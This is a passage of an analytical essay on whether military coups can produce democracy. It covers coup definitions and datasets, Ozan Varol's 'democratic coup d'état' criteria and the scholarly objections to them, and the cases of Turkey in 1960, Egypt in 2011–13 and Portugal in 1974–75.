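# Can a military coup lead to democracy? The "democratic coup d'état" thesis and the evidence

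## What counts as a coup, and what is being claimed

On 18 February 2010, soldiers in Niger stormed the presidential palace and arrested the president, Mamadou Tandja. Tandja had won free elections in 1999, but in 2009 he dissolved the National Assembly and pushed through a referendum that gave him three more years in office. The officers who removed him oversaw free elections early in 2011, and a former opposition leader, Mahamadou Issoufou, became president.

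A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already belong to the state, usually soldiers. Although this is an undemocratic way to change a government, Niger's 2010 coup was followed by elected government until soldiers overthrew an elected president in 2023. Some scholars conclude that a coup against a dictator can open the way to democracy. Others reply that Niger is an exception and that coups against dictators mostly bring in new dictators. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines a coup and a democracy, and people in this debate are often arguing about different claims.

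### The definition

Much of the statistical work on coups uses the definition in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). It defines a coup attempt as an "illegal and overt" effort by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting chief executive. Earlier scholars had disagreed about nearly every part of this definition.

The plotters of a coup must come from inside the state, but they need not be soldiers. Several older lists covered only the armed forces. Powell and Thyne add civilian members of the government, because civilians sometimes start a coup alone and the army decides later whether it will succeed. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted this in 1962 and failed for lack of military support. Leaving out such failures makes coups look more successful than they are. A coup can have foreign backing as long as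 locals carry it out. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 counts despite the CIA's influence on it, but the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army drove him out.

A coup must target the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so Powell and Thyne leave the episode out.

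The attempt must also be illegal. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, which Powell and Thyne treat as lawful political pressure. Under their definition, an attempt need not be violent, and most coups are bloodless, but it must involve an overt move to take power. This excludes plots and rumours, which are hard to verify and which governments have a motive to invent as a pretext for repression.

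A coup attempt is *successful*, on this definition, if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered defining success as installing a government of the plotters' choosing, but rejected this because plotters do not always want to govern. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the coup leaders barred members of the military from standing in the elections. Success does not depend on whether democracy follows, so Idi Amin's seizure of power in 1971 and the arrest of Tandja in 2010 both count as successful coups.

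### Revolutions, mutinies and self-coups

In a revolution, the mass of the population forces the ruler out. South Korean students protested and rioted in 1960 and President Rhee eventually resigned, but nobody inside the government tried to seize power, so there was no coup. A revolution and a coup can happen together, as when soldiers move against a ruler whom crowds are already trying to bring down.

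A mutiny is a revolt within the armed forces or the police against senior officers rather than the government. Powell and Thyne's example is a group of Nepalese police who rebelled over bad food rations. The distinction depends on what the rebels want, which outsiders may not know, so some cases are hard to classify. In August 2026, according to Premium Times' *Failed Coup* (2026), soldiers in Niger took the capital's airport and an air base and tried to breach the perimeter of the presidential palace. The authorities called it a mutiny. Powell and Thyne have tentatively entered it in their data as a coup attempt, which seems more accurate because the soldiers attacked the palace.

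In a *self-coup*, or *autogolpe*, a leader already in office illegally takes more power or refuses to give it up. This is close to the original meaning of "coup". Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *A Coup at the Capitol?*, trace the word to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for bold and lawless acts by princes in defence of the common good. Writers regularly applied it to acts against a ruler only after the French Revolution. Scholars now mostly reserve "coup" for the removal of an executive, and Powell and Thyne discarded 52 self-coups from the older lists.

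That choice keeps the data clean but makes a case like Niger's harder to judge. The definition includes the soldiers' coup against Tandja but excludes the earlier breach of the constitution that prompted it, his extension of his own term in 2009. Two contributors to the same collection, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba, suggest classifying all such events by whether they remove an executive or keep one in power, and by how far they break with the constitution. They add that keeping an executive in power this way may be more dangerous for democracy than removing one.

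### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, which gave them 2,141 entries for the years 1950 to 2006. Many of these lacked a month or a day. After matching 882 entries to dated ones, they had 1,259 alleged coups to check. Two or more sources agreed on the date and outcome of 377, and they confirmed another 73 from historical accounts. They rejected the other 809. For 171 of the rejected events, they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. They then searched the news up to 2010 and found seven more cases. The final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts succeeded.

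So nearly two-thirds of the coups that earlier scholars had alleged did not meet one reasonable definition. Other researchers have since used different definitions. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) presents the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers only coups by military officers and requires ten days in power instead of seven. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has the broadest coverage and includes conspiracies that never became attempts. The Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation that also rates countries' political institutions, keeps its own list.

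| Dataset | Years | Events | Successful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, as first published | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49.5% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 39.6% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |
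| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

The totals of 475 and 477 are nearly identical, but Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. Some of the dropped events had civilian leaders, a few looked like mutinies, and for others no source identified the plotters.

Researchers disagree about whether the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 counts as a coup. The Cline Center codes it as a coup event, classifying it as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup". In the introduction to *A Coup at the Capitol?*, Powell and Ben Hammou point out that the standard definitions require an act against the incumbent, and the rioters were trying to keep the incumbent in office. Drew Kinney, another contributor to that collection, argues that it was still a civilian-led coup attempt.

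Another dataset, Colpus, is most useful for how it sorts coups. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) separates coups that aim to replace the leader but keep the ruling coalition from coups that aim to change the coalition itself. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) classifies 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 by whether they were led by civilians or by junior, middle-ranking or senior officers.

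By October 2024 Powell and Thyne's list contained 491 coup attempts, of which 245 had succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put the figure at "more than 490" in July 2026. Powell and Thyne have since added the Niger attempt and announced that substantial revisions are coming. The Cline Center's total of 1,161 dates from February 2026. Two revisions, in January 2025 and February 2026, added 161 events to its earlier list of 1,000. By the Cline Center's own account, 66 of those were events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from Colpus. Most of the 16 percent increase came from re-examining old cases, which is a reason not to read much into such totals.

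These disagreements matter here because only a minority of coups have led to democracy, and when there are few relevant cases, reclassifying a handful of events can change an estimate.

### Measuring democracy

Researchers measure democracy in two ways. The Polity score, which the Center for Systemic Peace publishes, rates a country's institutions each year from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The other method classifies a country each year as either a democracy or an autocracy, under which democratization means a change from autocracy to democracy.

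A scale and a yes-or-no classification can give different results for the same events. Suppose a junta frees political prisoners and legalises parties but holds no election that could remove it, and the country's score rises from −7 to −1. That is a large gain on the scale, but a researcher using the yes-or-no classification would record no democratization. Because the scale counts partial change, "more democracy" after coups may mean that dictatorships ended or only that they became less repressive.

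Yes-or-no classifications usually go further and divide a country's autocratic years into separate regimes. This allows a researcher to distinguish the three things that can happen after a coup against a dictator:

- The regime survives under a new leader. In Nigeria in 1975 Brigadier Murtala Muhammed replaced General Yakubu Gowon, and neither the ruling group nor the rules of government changed.
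- A new autocracy replaces the old one, as when Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote's civilian government in Uganda in 1971. The literature's term for this is *adverse regime change*.
- The dictatorship gives way to democracy, as in Niger in 2010.

Niger's coups have had more than one of these outcomes. The 1974 and 1996 coups set up new dictatorships, and the 1999 coup led to the elections that Tandja won.

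The term "adverse regime change" has two meanings. The Center for Systemic Peace applies it to successful coups after which the Polity score falls by six points or more, or central authority nearly collapses. Albrecht and colleagues use it to mean the replacement of one autocracy by another, whether or not the new one is harsher, and this report follows their usage from here on. The classification they rely on records 116 changes from autocracy to democracy since 1950 and 114 from one autocracy to another, counting all causes and not only coups. Dictatorships that fell were therefore about as likely to be followed by another dictatorship as by a democracy, so a comparison that looks only at whether the dictator was removed leaves out whether democracy followed.

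### Three claims

"Coups can lead to democracy" may mean at least three things.

The thesis may be a claim about possibility, namely that some coups have been followed by democracy. One good case is enough to establish this, and Niger in 2010 is such a case. Nobody in the dispute seriously denies the claim, but it is weak because "followed by" does not mean "caused by". To show that the coup led to democracy even in Niger, one would need some view of what President Tandja would have done, and what others would have done to him, if the soldiers had not acted.

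The thesis may mean that a coup makes democracy more likely than it would otherwise have been. A collection of successful cases cannot establish this, because it leaves out the coups that ended badly and the dictatorships that democratized without one. Testing the claim requires comparing dictatorships that had coups with similar dictatorships that did not, and it is hard to establish that they are similar. A regime that is already collapsing may be more likely both to have a coup and to democratize, in which case the two will be correlated even if the coup has no effect. Even if coups do make democracy more likely, it may still be unlikely after one. For example, if 2 in 100 dictatorships became democracies over some period without a coup and 6 in 100 did with one, a coup would triple the chance of democracy, but 94 in 100 dictatorships that had coups would still not become democracies.

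Finally, the thesis may be a claim about justification, that someone can be right to stage or support a coup before knowing how it will turn out. Neither of the other claims settles this. A coup could be a reasonable gamble in unusual circumstances even if coups in general do nothing for democracy, and a modest average benefit would not give any particular group of officers the right to act on their own judgement. Justification depends on what people could have known at the time, including the record of similar coups, the other ways of removing the ruler, the chance of failure (about half of all attempts fail), and the harm that a failed or broken promise would do. It also requires a moral premise about who is entitled to decide.

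Coup leaders' claims to be acting for democracy are very weak evidence of what they will do. Powell and Thyne don't code coups by motive, partly because coup leaders "almost inevitably couch their goals in terms of democracy promotion and freedom". The officers who arrested Tandja called themselves the Supreme Council for the Restoration of Democracy, and they held the elections. Fourteen months earlier, in Guinea, Captain Dadis Camara had taken power as head of a National Committee for Democracy and Development, and some citizens had welcomed him too. In September 2009 his security forces killed more than 150 people at an anti-government protest.

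## Varol's criteria for a democratic coup, and the objections to them

Coup leaders of every kind promise democracy, so their promises cannot be used to tell Niger's 2010 coup apart from the many that only brought in a new dictator. Ozan Varol, a law professor at Lewis & Clark Law School, proposed a list of attributes that might distinguish them. He coined the term "democratic coup d'état" in *The Democratic Coup d'État* (2012), an article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*.

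Varol argues against a view he found throughout the legal literature, that all coups are the work of power-hungry officers who want to rule indefinitely. He saw the same attitude in American law, which forbids financial aid to a country whose "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup or decree". That example does not fit well, because a rule about elected leaders would have left the United States free to fund the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, his main case. Varol concedes that every coup is undemocratic in that soldiers take power by force, but he claims that some promote democracy by removing a dictatorship and handing power to elected leaders.

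Varol's book for general readers, also titled *The Democratic Coup d'État* (2017), puts the thesis in one sentence: "Sometimes democracy is established through a military coup." The book adds many cases, from the Athenian navy's stand against a tyrannical government in 411 BC to twentieth-century coups in Guinea-Bissau and Colombia. Varol was born in Istanbul under military rule, the year after the brutal coup of 1980, and his parents burned their left-wing books for fear of prison. He writes that for most of his life he was quick to condemn all military coups.

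### The seven attributes

Common Dreams (2013), an American news site, reprinted the list from the 2012 article. A coup is democratic, in Varol's sense, if it has these seven attributes:

1. The coup is against an authoritarian or totalitarian regime.
2. The military is responding to popular opposition to that regime.
3. The leader refuses to step down in response to the opposition.
4. The military is highly respected in the country, ordinarily because military service is compulsory.
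5. The military carries out the coup to overthrow the regime.
6. The military facilitates free and fair elections within a short time.
7. The coup ends with a transfer of power to democratically elected leaders.

Varol uses the political scientist Samuel Huntington's definition of democracy as a regime that selects its leaders through free and fair elections. This is a yes-or-no test, and it doesn't cover the courts or who controls the army.

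The framework excludes elected governments because voters can remove them. In *Guest Post*, Varol (2013) quotes the article's rule that a coup can be democratic only when elections offer no real way to depose a leader who will not give up power. On that basis, he concluded that the July 2013 coup against Egypt's elected president was not democratic. *Tailgating with the 'divided' Pharaohs*, a student column in The DM Archives, applies the same list of attributes to the same coup and concludes that it was democratic. People can disagree even about attributes that look factual, and they disagree most about the word "authoritarian".

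### What the military takes in return

Varol treats the people as a principal and the military as their agent in a democratic coup. Voters control ordinary politicians by choosing among candidates, watching what the winners do and voting them out, but under a junta they can usually do none of these things. Varol therefore expects the military to look after itself during the transition and to write its preferences into the new constitution, which he calls entrenchment. In his reply to four legal scholars who discussed the article online, Varol (2012, *HILJ Symposium*) describes the result as a "Faustian bargain" in which the people get rid of a dictator and the military gets a privileged place in the new order.

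Entrenchment takes three forms, and Turkey after its 1960 coup supplies an example of each.

In *procedural* entrenchment, the military arranges the transition to produce a constitution that favours it. Turkey's officers picked the people who drafted the new constitution. Varol adds that the timing and order of the steps can also affect the result.

In *substantive* entrenchment, the military reserves powers for itself in the constitution. Turkey's constitution, for example, created a National Security Council, which officers dominated and which gave them a say in policy for decades.

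In *institutional* entrenchment, the military sets up bodies that elected majorities do not control and that keep protecting its preferences after it leaves office. One such body in Turkey was a constitutional court.

David Landau, a constitutional lawyer, thinks courts are probably the least dangerous of these devices, because the military stays in the background and a court may grow into an ordinary judicial role (Landau 2012, *HILJ Symposium*). He worries more about clauses that make the army the guardian of the constitution, since nobody can tell in advance what such a clause permits. He suggests treating all these provisions as temporary, and giving them an expiry date or making them easier to amend over time.

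None of the seven attributes concerns entrenchment, so a coup could satisfy all of them and still leave the army with a veto over the elected government. Varol says openly that he makes no judgement about the quality of the resulting democracy. His position is consistent, but it means that the term "democratic coup" implies less than most readers will assume.

### Turkey in 1960

Varol's favourable view of the Turkish coup comes partly from his grandparents' generation, who lived through it. In May 1960, officers overthrew the government of Adnan Menderes. Varol describes that government as authoritarian and says that after an eighteen-month transition Turkey had a genuine multiparty democracy, a thriving civil society and the most liberal constitution in its history.

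A reader commenting on Varol's reply to his critics pointed out that Menderes's party had won the 1957 general election and that the next one was due in 1961. By Varol's own rule, the coup qualifies as democratic only if Menderes would have refused to leave office after losing that next election, which can only be predicted because he never got to contest it.

The junta also put the politicians it had overthrown before a special tribunal. In September 1961 it hanged Menderes, his foreign minister and his finance minister. *Democratic Coup In Eritrea*, an essay on the Eritrean site Awate.com that applies Varol's list to Eritrea, adds that the junta purged more than 500 judges and prosecutors and forced 235 generals and about 3,000 other officers into retirement. Turks voted in October 1961, but a court had already dissolved Menderes's party, so the winner of the previous election could not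 compete. That election meets Varol's sixth attribute only on a generous reading of "free and fair", and nothing on his list covers how a junta treats the people it removes.

The junta was split between moderates and radicals, so the handover of power was not simply the military's decision. According to Esen's *Civil Military Relations in Turkey*, the opposition leader İsmet İnönü worked with the moderates to purge the radicals and restore parliamentary rule. Once in office, he had to put down two more coup attempts, in 1962 and 1963, both led by Colonel Talat Aydemir. If the radicals had won, a coup with the same crowds and the same target might have ended in a long dictatorship.

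### Egypt from February 2011 to June 2012

Varol wrote the article in response to the Egyptian case, which is also the clearest example of how his criteria work over time. On 11 February 2011, after weeks of mass protest, the Egyptian military removed President Hosni Mubarak. The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of generals, took over the government and promised elections.

An observer in Cairo that evening could have confirmed the first four attributes. Mubarak's regime was authoritarian, millions opposed it, he had refused to step down, and the conscript army was widely respected. The fifth was harder to confirm, because the generals who removed Mubarak had served him for years and might have sacrificed him to save the regime. The military had only promised to meet the last two.

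| Attribute | When an observer can check it | 11 February 2011 | 30 June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian regime | On the day | Yes | Yes |
| Popular opposition | On the day | Yes | Yes |
| Leader refuses to step down | On the day | Yes | Yes |
| Respected military | On the day, roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Coup aims to overthrow the regime | Only in part on the day | Unclear | Arguable |
| Free elections within a short time | Afterwards | Promised | Yes, after 16 months |
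| Transfer of power to elected leaders | Afterwards | Promised | Yes |

Varol classified Egypt's coup as democratic before it had met his last two criteria, free and fair elections and a transfer of power to elected leaders. The abstract of a draft circulating by September 2011 lists Egypt as one of three case studies of the democratic coup, but Egyptians had not yet elected a parliament or a president.

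Voting for parliament began that November, which would have given an observer grounds for optimism. But the generals were also proposing constitutional principles that, according to Landau, would have let the army set its own budget and discipline its own members. In mid-June 2012, the Supreme Constitutional Court dissolved the new parliament, which the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest Islamist movement, had dominated. Partlett, who also discussed Varol's article, cites reporting that senior judges had been in close contact with the military since the start of the transition. An observer that week could reasonably have concluded that the generals had let people vote and then cancelled the result.

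Two weeks later, at the end of June, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood took office after winning the presidential election, so the coup of February 2011 now met Varol's criteria. But the army had received privileges in return for its cooperation. According to Brookings' *Egypt's New Revolution Puts Democracy in Danger*, under Morsi it had a veto over national security policy, an untaxed business empire and immunity from prosecution.

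In July 2013 the same army overthrew Morsi. Varol's seventh attribute requires power to pass to elected leaders but sets no minimum time for them to hold it. If a handover is enough, Egypt's 2011 coup remains a democratic coup, although the elected president lasted about a year. Requiring the handover to last would mean choosing a number of years, and any verdict would be provisional until those years had passed. In his 2017 book Varol writes that Egypt's transition "later took a turn for the worse", but he still credits the 2011 coup with the first democratic elections in the country's history.

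Egypt also tests Varol's claim about self-interest. In September 2012 he wrote that the generals had at first found the Brotherhood useful for keeping order and protecting the army's privileges, but had turned against it when it grew too ambitious. He argued that by resisting the Brotherhood they had promoted political pluralism as a by-product. Ten months later the same interests led them to remove the elected president. Self-interest explains both episodes well enough, but no one in 2012 could have used it to predict whether the generals would promote pluralism or overthrow the president.

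The best case for the 2011 coup rests on what might have happened without it. World Politics Review's *Democratic Detour* argues that Egypt probably would not have held elections if the army had obeyed Mubarak and crushed the protesters. Varol suggests that Egypt might have become another Syria. Both compare the coup with a massacre or a civil war, but there was at least one other possibility. In Tunisia a month earlier, the army had refused to fire on protesters and had not taken power itself.

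### Is the thesis true by definition?

Someone deciding whether to support a coup needs to know beforehand whether democracy is likely to follow. Varol's seven criteria are little help, because two of them, free elections and a handover of power, describe the outcome. If a coup must meet both to count as democratic, then "democratic coups lead to democracy" is true by definition, even if every junta but one breaks its promise to give up power.

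A reviewer for the law site Jotwell, who admired the article, called the requirement of prompt elections "problematic as a criterion for real-time evaluation" because any reasonably sophisticated military will promise them.

Removing the outcome from the definition would make the thesis testable. The thesis would then be that coups by respected armies against unpopular dictators who refuse to leave are followed by democracy more often than other coups are. Varol does not test this, because his three cases had all led to elections or seemed about to, and he leaves out promising coups that did not lead to democracy.

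Public support on the day of a coup may not be a good sign. According to an article in the Journal of Democracy, Africans who welcome military intervention tend to want it to be brief and corrective, while recent coup leaders on the continent have held on to power. Several of those coups removed elected presidents, so this is only indirect evidence about coups against dictators.

Varol's best reply to the charge of circularity is that he is describing a type of event and makes no prediction. The book's central sentence begins with "sometimes", and its preface disclaims any "grand theory". For this purpose, a definition can reasonably include the outcome. One can define an edible mushroom as one that does not poison people who eat it, and still discover that some mushrooms are edible. Similarly, if lawyers had claimed that no coup leads to democracy, a few good examples would refute them.

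I think this reply succeeds against the view Varol set out to refute, but the definition it relies on can't be used to identify a democratic coup before the outcome is known.

Varol sometimes prescribes as well as describes. In 2013 he wrote that democratic coups are for extreme circumstances, when legal ways of removing a dictator would be futile, which is a rule about when to act. I-CONnect's *Egypt* (2013), a post on a constitutional law blog, summarised his article as showing that some coups are justifiable. In his book, Varol also asks what distinguishes armies that help to build democracies from armies that destroy them. Part of his answer is that the helpful ones consist largely of citizen-soldiers, respond to international democratic norms and concentrate on foreign threats. An observer can check for these traits before a coup, so evidence could refute his claim.

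Three years before Varol's article, the economist Paul Collier made a different argument that avoided the circularity. In New Humanist's *In praise of the coup* (2009), he treated coups mainly as a threat that could stop rulers from stealing elections. International monitors already judged whether elections were free and fair, but their verdicts had no consequences. As the blog post *Smart Coups?* (2009) quotes him, Collier wanted the major democracies to promise to protect a government from coups if it had won a fair election. A government that cheated would lose that protection. In Prospect's *More coups please*, he called coups an "unguided missile" that hits decent and corrupt regimes alike, and proposed this arrangement as the guidance system.

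Collier's test uses only facts available before the coup, so it could guide a decision. But it only identifies which ruler to remove and does not constrain the officers who remove him. A stolen election may show that a ruler deserves to go, but it is not evidence that the officers will hold a fairer one.

### Objections from other legal scholars

Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar, rejects the idea of a democratic coup. "By definition, a coup cannot be democratic", he writes in a passage that Brad Roth, a political scientist and lawyer, quotes in *HILJ Symposium*. Albert defines a coup as an unlawful seizure of power without popular consent, so he considers it illegitimate whatever its outcome. Roth answers that this is a tautology. He is right, but the same objection applies to Varol. Albert's definition guarantees that no coup is democratic and Varol's that every democratic coup produces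 an elected government, so neither is evidence of what soldiers do after they overthrow a dictator.

Albert's definition does have a substantive argument behind it, based on consent. He accepts some breaks with the constitution. *Democracy and Revolution*, a response to his work, quotes his view that a revolution is democratic when challengers use non-constitutional means "with the consent of their fellow citizens". If illegality is acceptable in a revolution, it cannot be the reason to reject all coups, so the case against them has to rest on the lack of consent. Varol can point to the crowds in Cairo as evidence of consent, but Albert can fairly reply that wanting a dictator gone is not the same as agreeing to be governed by generals.

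Roth agrees with Varol that coups can lead to democracy, but criticizes him for writing of "the people" and "the military" as if each had a single will. Rival groups act in the name of both, as Turkey's divided junta did. Roth also thinks that Varol reduces democracy to a procedure. He argues that people fight over the word "democracy" because it stands for legitimate authority, and that a group that expects an election to threaten its basic interests will not accept the result as democratic just because the votes were counted honestly. Varol agrees that a constitutional democracy needs more than elections, but replies that elections are the first step towards one and that elected governments use far less violence against their citizens than authoritarian ones do.

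Joel Colón-Ríos, a constitutional theorist, argues in *HILJ Symposium* that how a country gets its constitution matters as much as what the constitution says. He sets three conditions for a democratic constitution. It must come out of an open and participatory process, it must protect the rights that democracy needs, and the people must be able to change it democratically. A coup cannot meet the first condition by itself, but soldiers could help to meet it if they called an elected assembly to write the constitution, put the draft to a referendum and otherwise did not interfere. He would reserve the term "democratic coup" almost entirely for such cases.

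Varol answers that by this standard the United States is not a democracy, because an unrepresentative group of men wrote its constitution in secret. He adds that countries can repair a bad beginning, as Portugal did in 1982 when it removed the military's constitutional role. This is a strong reply to the claim that a flawed founding spoils everything after it, but a weaker one to Colón-Ríos's point about entrenchment. The same constitutional court could be a limit that voters chose for themselves through an open process or one that officers imposed on them. The difference lies in how the constitution was made, which Varol's seven attributes leave out.

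Landau accepts most of Varol's thesis but would rather do without the label "democratic coup". He argues that because "coup" is a term of condemnation, people fight over the word even when they agree on the facts. After Honduran soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica in 2009, his supporters called it a classic coup, and his opponents called it a lawful defence against a would-be dictator. With Varol's term available, the opponents could have called it a democratic coup. Landau proposes that scholars drop such labels and study how transitions differ, including who leads them, what the leaders want and what constrains them. Varol agrees that the loaded words should go eventually, but says that their erosion "needs to start somewhere".

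## Portugal, 1974 to 1982

Portugal is Varol's main case and a standard example in the wider debate. On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly middle-ranking officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. The Portuguese elected a constituent assembly in 1975 and a parliament and a president in 1976, and in 1982 parliament removed the military's last constitutional powers over civilian government. But the officers had soon quarrelled over their promise of democracy, and in March 1975 most of those at one stormy meeting wanted to cancel that year's election or postpone it indefinitely.

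### From a career grievance to a political programme

Portugal's rulers, António Salazar and from 1968 Marcelo Caetano, refused to give up the country's African colonies. Guerrilla wars began in Angola in 1961, Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964, and about 7,700 Portuguese soldiers died in them. In the summer of 1973 the government was short of officers and issued two decrees that let conscript officers join the permanent corps after a short course. Career officers objected because the newcomers could overtake them in seniority. *O "Programa do Movimento das Forças Armadas"* (Leite Pinto, 2016) describes the captains' movement that formed that September as essentially an employment dispute at first.

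The movement turned political within weeks. On 24 November, 45 officers met outside Lisbon and considered three plans. They could seize power and hand it to a junta that would democratize the country. They could give the government a chance to legitimize itself through free elections under army supervision, after a referendum on the colonies. Or they could press purely military demands. A week later 86 officers, speaking for more than 200, narrowly chose the military demands over the coup. If the movement had kept to that decision, it would have remained a pressure group. But the men it put in charge leaned towards a coup, and the political and military situation was getting worse.

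In February 1974 General António de Spínola published a book, *Portugal and the Future*, that proposed turning the empire into a federation. The officers, who by then called themselves the Armed Forces Movement, decided to write their own programme rather than adopt his. Major Ernesto Melo Antunes drafted most of it, and Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho planned the military operation.

The Movement's programme committed it to a constituent assembly, elected within twelve months by universal, direct and secret suffrage. In the meantime, a junta of senior officers would choose a president from among its members, and he would appoint a civilian government of people from various "political groups and currents" (reprinted in Catalan in Eines, 2024). The Movement gave itself no role in these arrangements. According to *O Movimento das Forças Armadas e a Assembleia Constituinte na Revolução Portuguesa*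 (Rezola, 2012), the captains meant to carry out the coup and then hand over power. One of them, Martins Guerreiro, recalled in 2002 that they had wanted to make clear that they were creating a democracy, not putting Spínola or any other general in charge.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, cite Samuel Huntington for a common claim about the coup, that "democracy was not a goal at the outset". This is true of September 1973 but not of the day of the coup. By then the officers had a written programme that promised elections by a deadline, and they published it the next morning. Still, only a few men drafted the programme, so it is weak evidence of what some 400 wanted. The wish to end the wars united them, and the programme was vague about what kind of democracy would follow.

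### The coup and Spínola's fall

The Movement's troops took Lisbon on 25 April, and Caetano surrendered to Spínola that evening. The officers had asked people over the radio to stay at home, but crowds filled the streets. The secret police killed four people outside its headquarters, the only deaths that Leite Pinto attributes directly to the coup. In their first editions that day, newspapers could not report whether the plotters were on the right or the left. A coup by General Kaúlza de Arriaga, a hardliner, had seemed just as possible.

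That night, after Caetano had gone, the generals of the new junta revised the programme. Spínola struck out the clause that recognised the colonies' right to self-determination. General Francisco da Costa Gomes arranged for the secret police to continue in Africa under another name. One captain later recalled that his colleagues had threatened to set the tanks moving again. The captains saved most of the text, including the elections, but if the generals had insisted on more changes, the officers behind the coup could have split before they had formed a government.

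Over the following week, crowds marched to barracks across the country to thank the soldiers. *Civil Resistance and Democracy in the Portuguese Revolution* (Palacios Cerezales, 2017) argues that this reception changed the officers by giving them legitimacy that did not depend on rank. In many units, captains began to overrule their colonels.

Spínola, now president, wanted to keep links with the colonies and slow the transition. In July 1974 his prime minister, Adelino da Palma Carlos, proposed electing a president that October under a provisional constitution and postponing the constituent assembly until November 1976. Diogo Freitas do Amaral, who led a new conservative party, believed the plan would have dissolved the Movement and given Spínola something like de Gaulle's powers. The plan might still have led to democracy, but the country would have had a strong president more than two years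 before it had a permanent constitution to limit him. The plan failed, and Palma Carlos resigned. His successor was Vasco Gonçalves, a colonel who later led the Movement's radicals.

In September Spínola's supporters called a demonstration of the "silent majority" in Lisbon. Trade unionists and left-wing activists, who feared a coup, barricaded the roads. Spínola ordered the army to clear the barricades, but the Movement's troops sided with the people who had built them. He resigned, and Costa Gomes replaced him.

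According to Rezola, the captains did not withdraw from politics as planned because the general they had put in office tried to change the timetable. They decided that someone had to watch over the programme and took on the job themselves. Within six months they had become the main threat to the election they had set out to protect.

### The election of April 1975

In May 1974 the Portuguese Communist Party called for free elections to a constituent assembly, but by the autumn it wanted more time before the vote. Its leader, Álvaro Cunhal, argued that after more than forty years of dictatorship many citizens were not ready to make an informed choice. Some left-wing socialists also thought an early vote risky. Others proposed that the Movement appoint 10 to 20 percent of the assembly's members. The Movement rejected this proposal in December and began negotiating an agreement with the parties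 on what the constitution would contain.

On 11 March 1975 officers close to Spínola attempted a coup. It failed, and Spínola fled to Spain. According to *A pacted transition?* (Castaño, 2024), most of the soldiers at the Movement's meeting that night were willing to cancel or indefinitely postpone the election, and only Costa Gomes's strong opposition stopped them. The Movement created a Council of the Revolution, made up entirely of officers, to head the state. The government nationalized the banks and through them gained control of much of industry and the press.

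The parties feared that the election would not be held, so they accepted nearly everything the soldiers asked for. In a pact signed on 11 April, they agreed to give the Council powers over the president and the government, and to let an assembly of soldiers join parliament in electing the president. In return, the election went ahead on 25 April 1975, the last day the programme allowed.

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had predicted that the election would be "a popularity contest with no significance". About 91 percent of the electorate voted. The Socialists won 37.8 percent, the centre-right Popular Democrats 26.4 percent and Freitas do Amaral's Christian Democrats 7.6 percent, so nearly 72 percent of voters chose parties that wanted a West European kind of democracy. The Communists and the other parties close to the Movement's radicals together won no more than 20 percent.

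Radical officers had campaigned for blank votes, but only 7 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled. This result is the closest the record comes to a test of whether the crowds of 1974 had consented to government by soldiers. It suggests that most had not, which supports Albert's point about consent.

Kissinger was right in the short term, because Gonçalves stayed in office. The assembly could only write a constitution, along lines the pact had already fixed. Cunhal argued that the Movement itself would have won if it had stood for election. The Movement's head of propaganda said that the votes of illiterate, church-controlled peasants in the north were worth less than those of class-conscious workers.

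### The summer and autumn of 1975

On 8 July the Movement's assembly approved a plan for an alliance between "the people" and the soldiers. The plan was built on local popular assemblies and left the elected assembly with no real role. The Socialists and then the Popular Democrats left the government and called on their supporters to protest in the streets.

The Socialists held rallies in Porto and Lisbon on 18 and 19 July. The Communists called them a reactionary coup and tried to block the roads, as they had against Spínola, but this time only committed militants turned out to help. Otelo de Carvalho, who commanded the troops around Lisbon, had the roadblocks there removed. The Socialist rallies drew enormous crowds, and the Catholic Church organised further rallies across the north.

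Many of these demonstrations ended in violence. Rioters attacked Communist and trade union premises in at least 45 municipalities and damaged more than 80 offices. Most local garrisons refused to fire on the rioters, and some soldiers joined in the looting. The government sent naval infantry to Braga, where their supposed warning shots killed two demonstrators, and withdrew the troops after a public outcry. The radicals could now keep order in the north only by shooting people who claimed to be the majority and had an election result to support the claim, and many officers who had sided with the radicals were unwilling to do that.

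In early August, nine members of the Council, led by Melo Antunes, published a manifesto that rejected "Eastern European style socialism" and endorsed pluralist democracy. They sent copies to the barracks for signature, and military units took sides. On 5 September the Movement's assembly removed Gonçalves. The Socialists and the Popular Democrats returned to the government, and the Communists accepted one seat in it.

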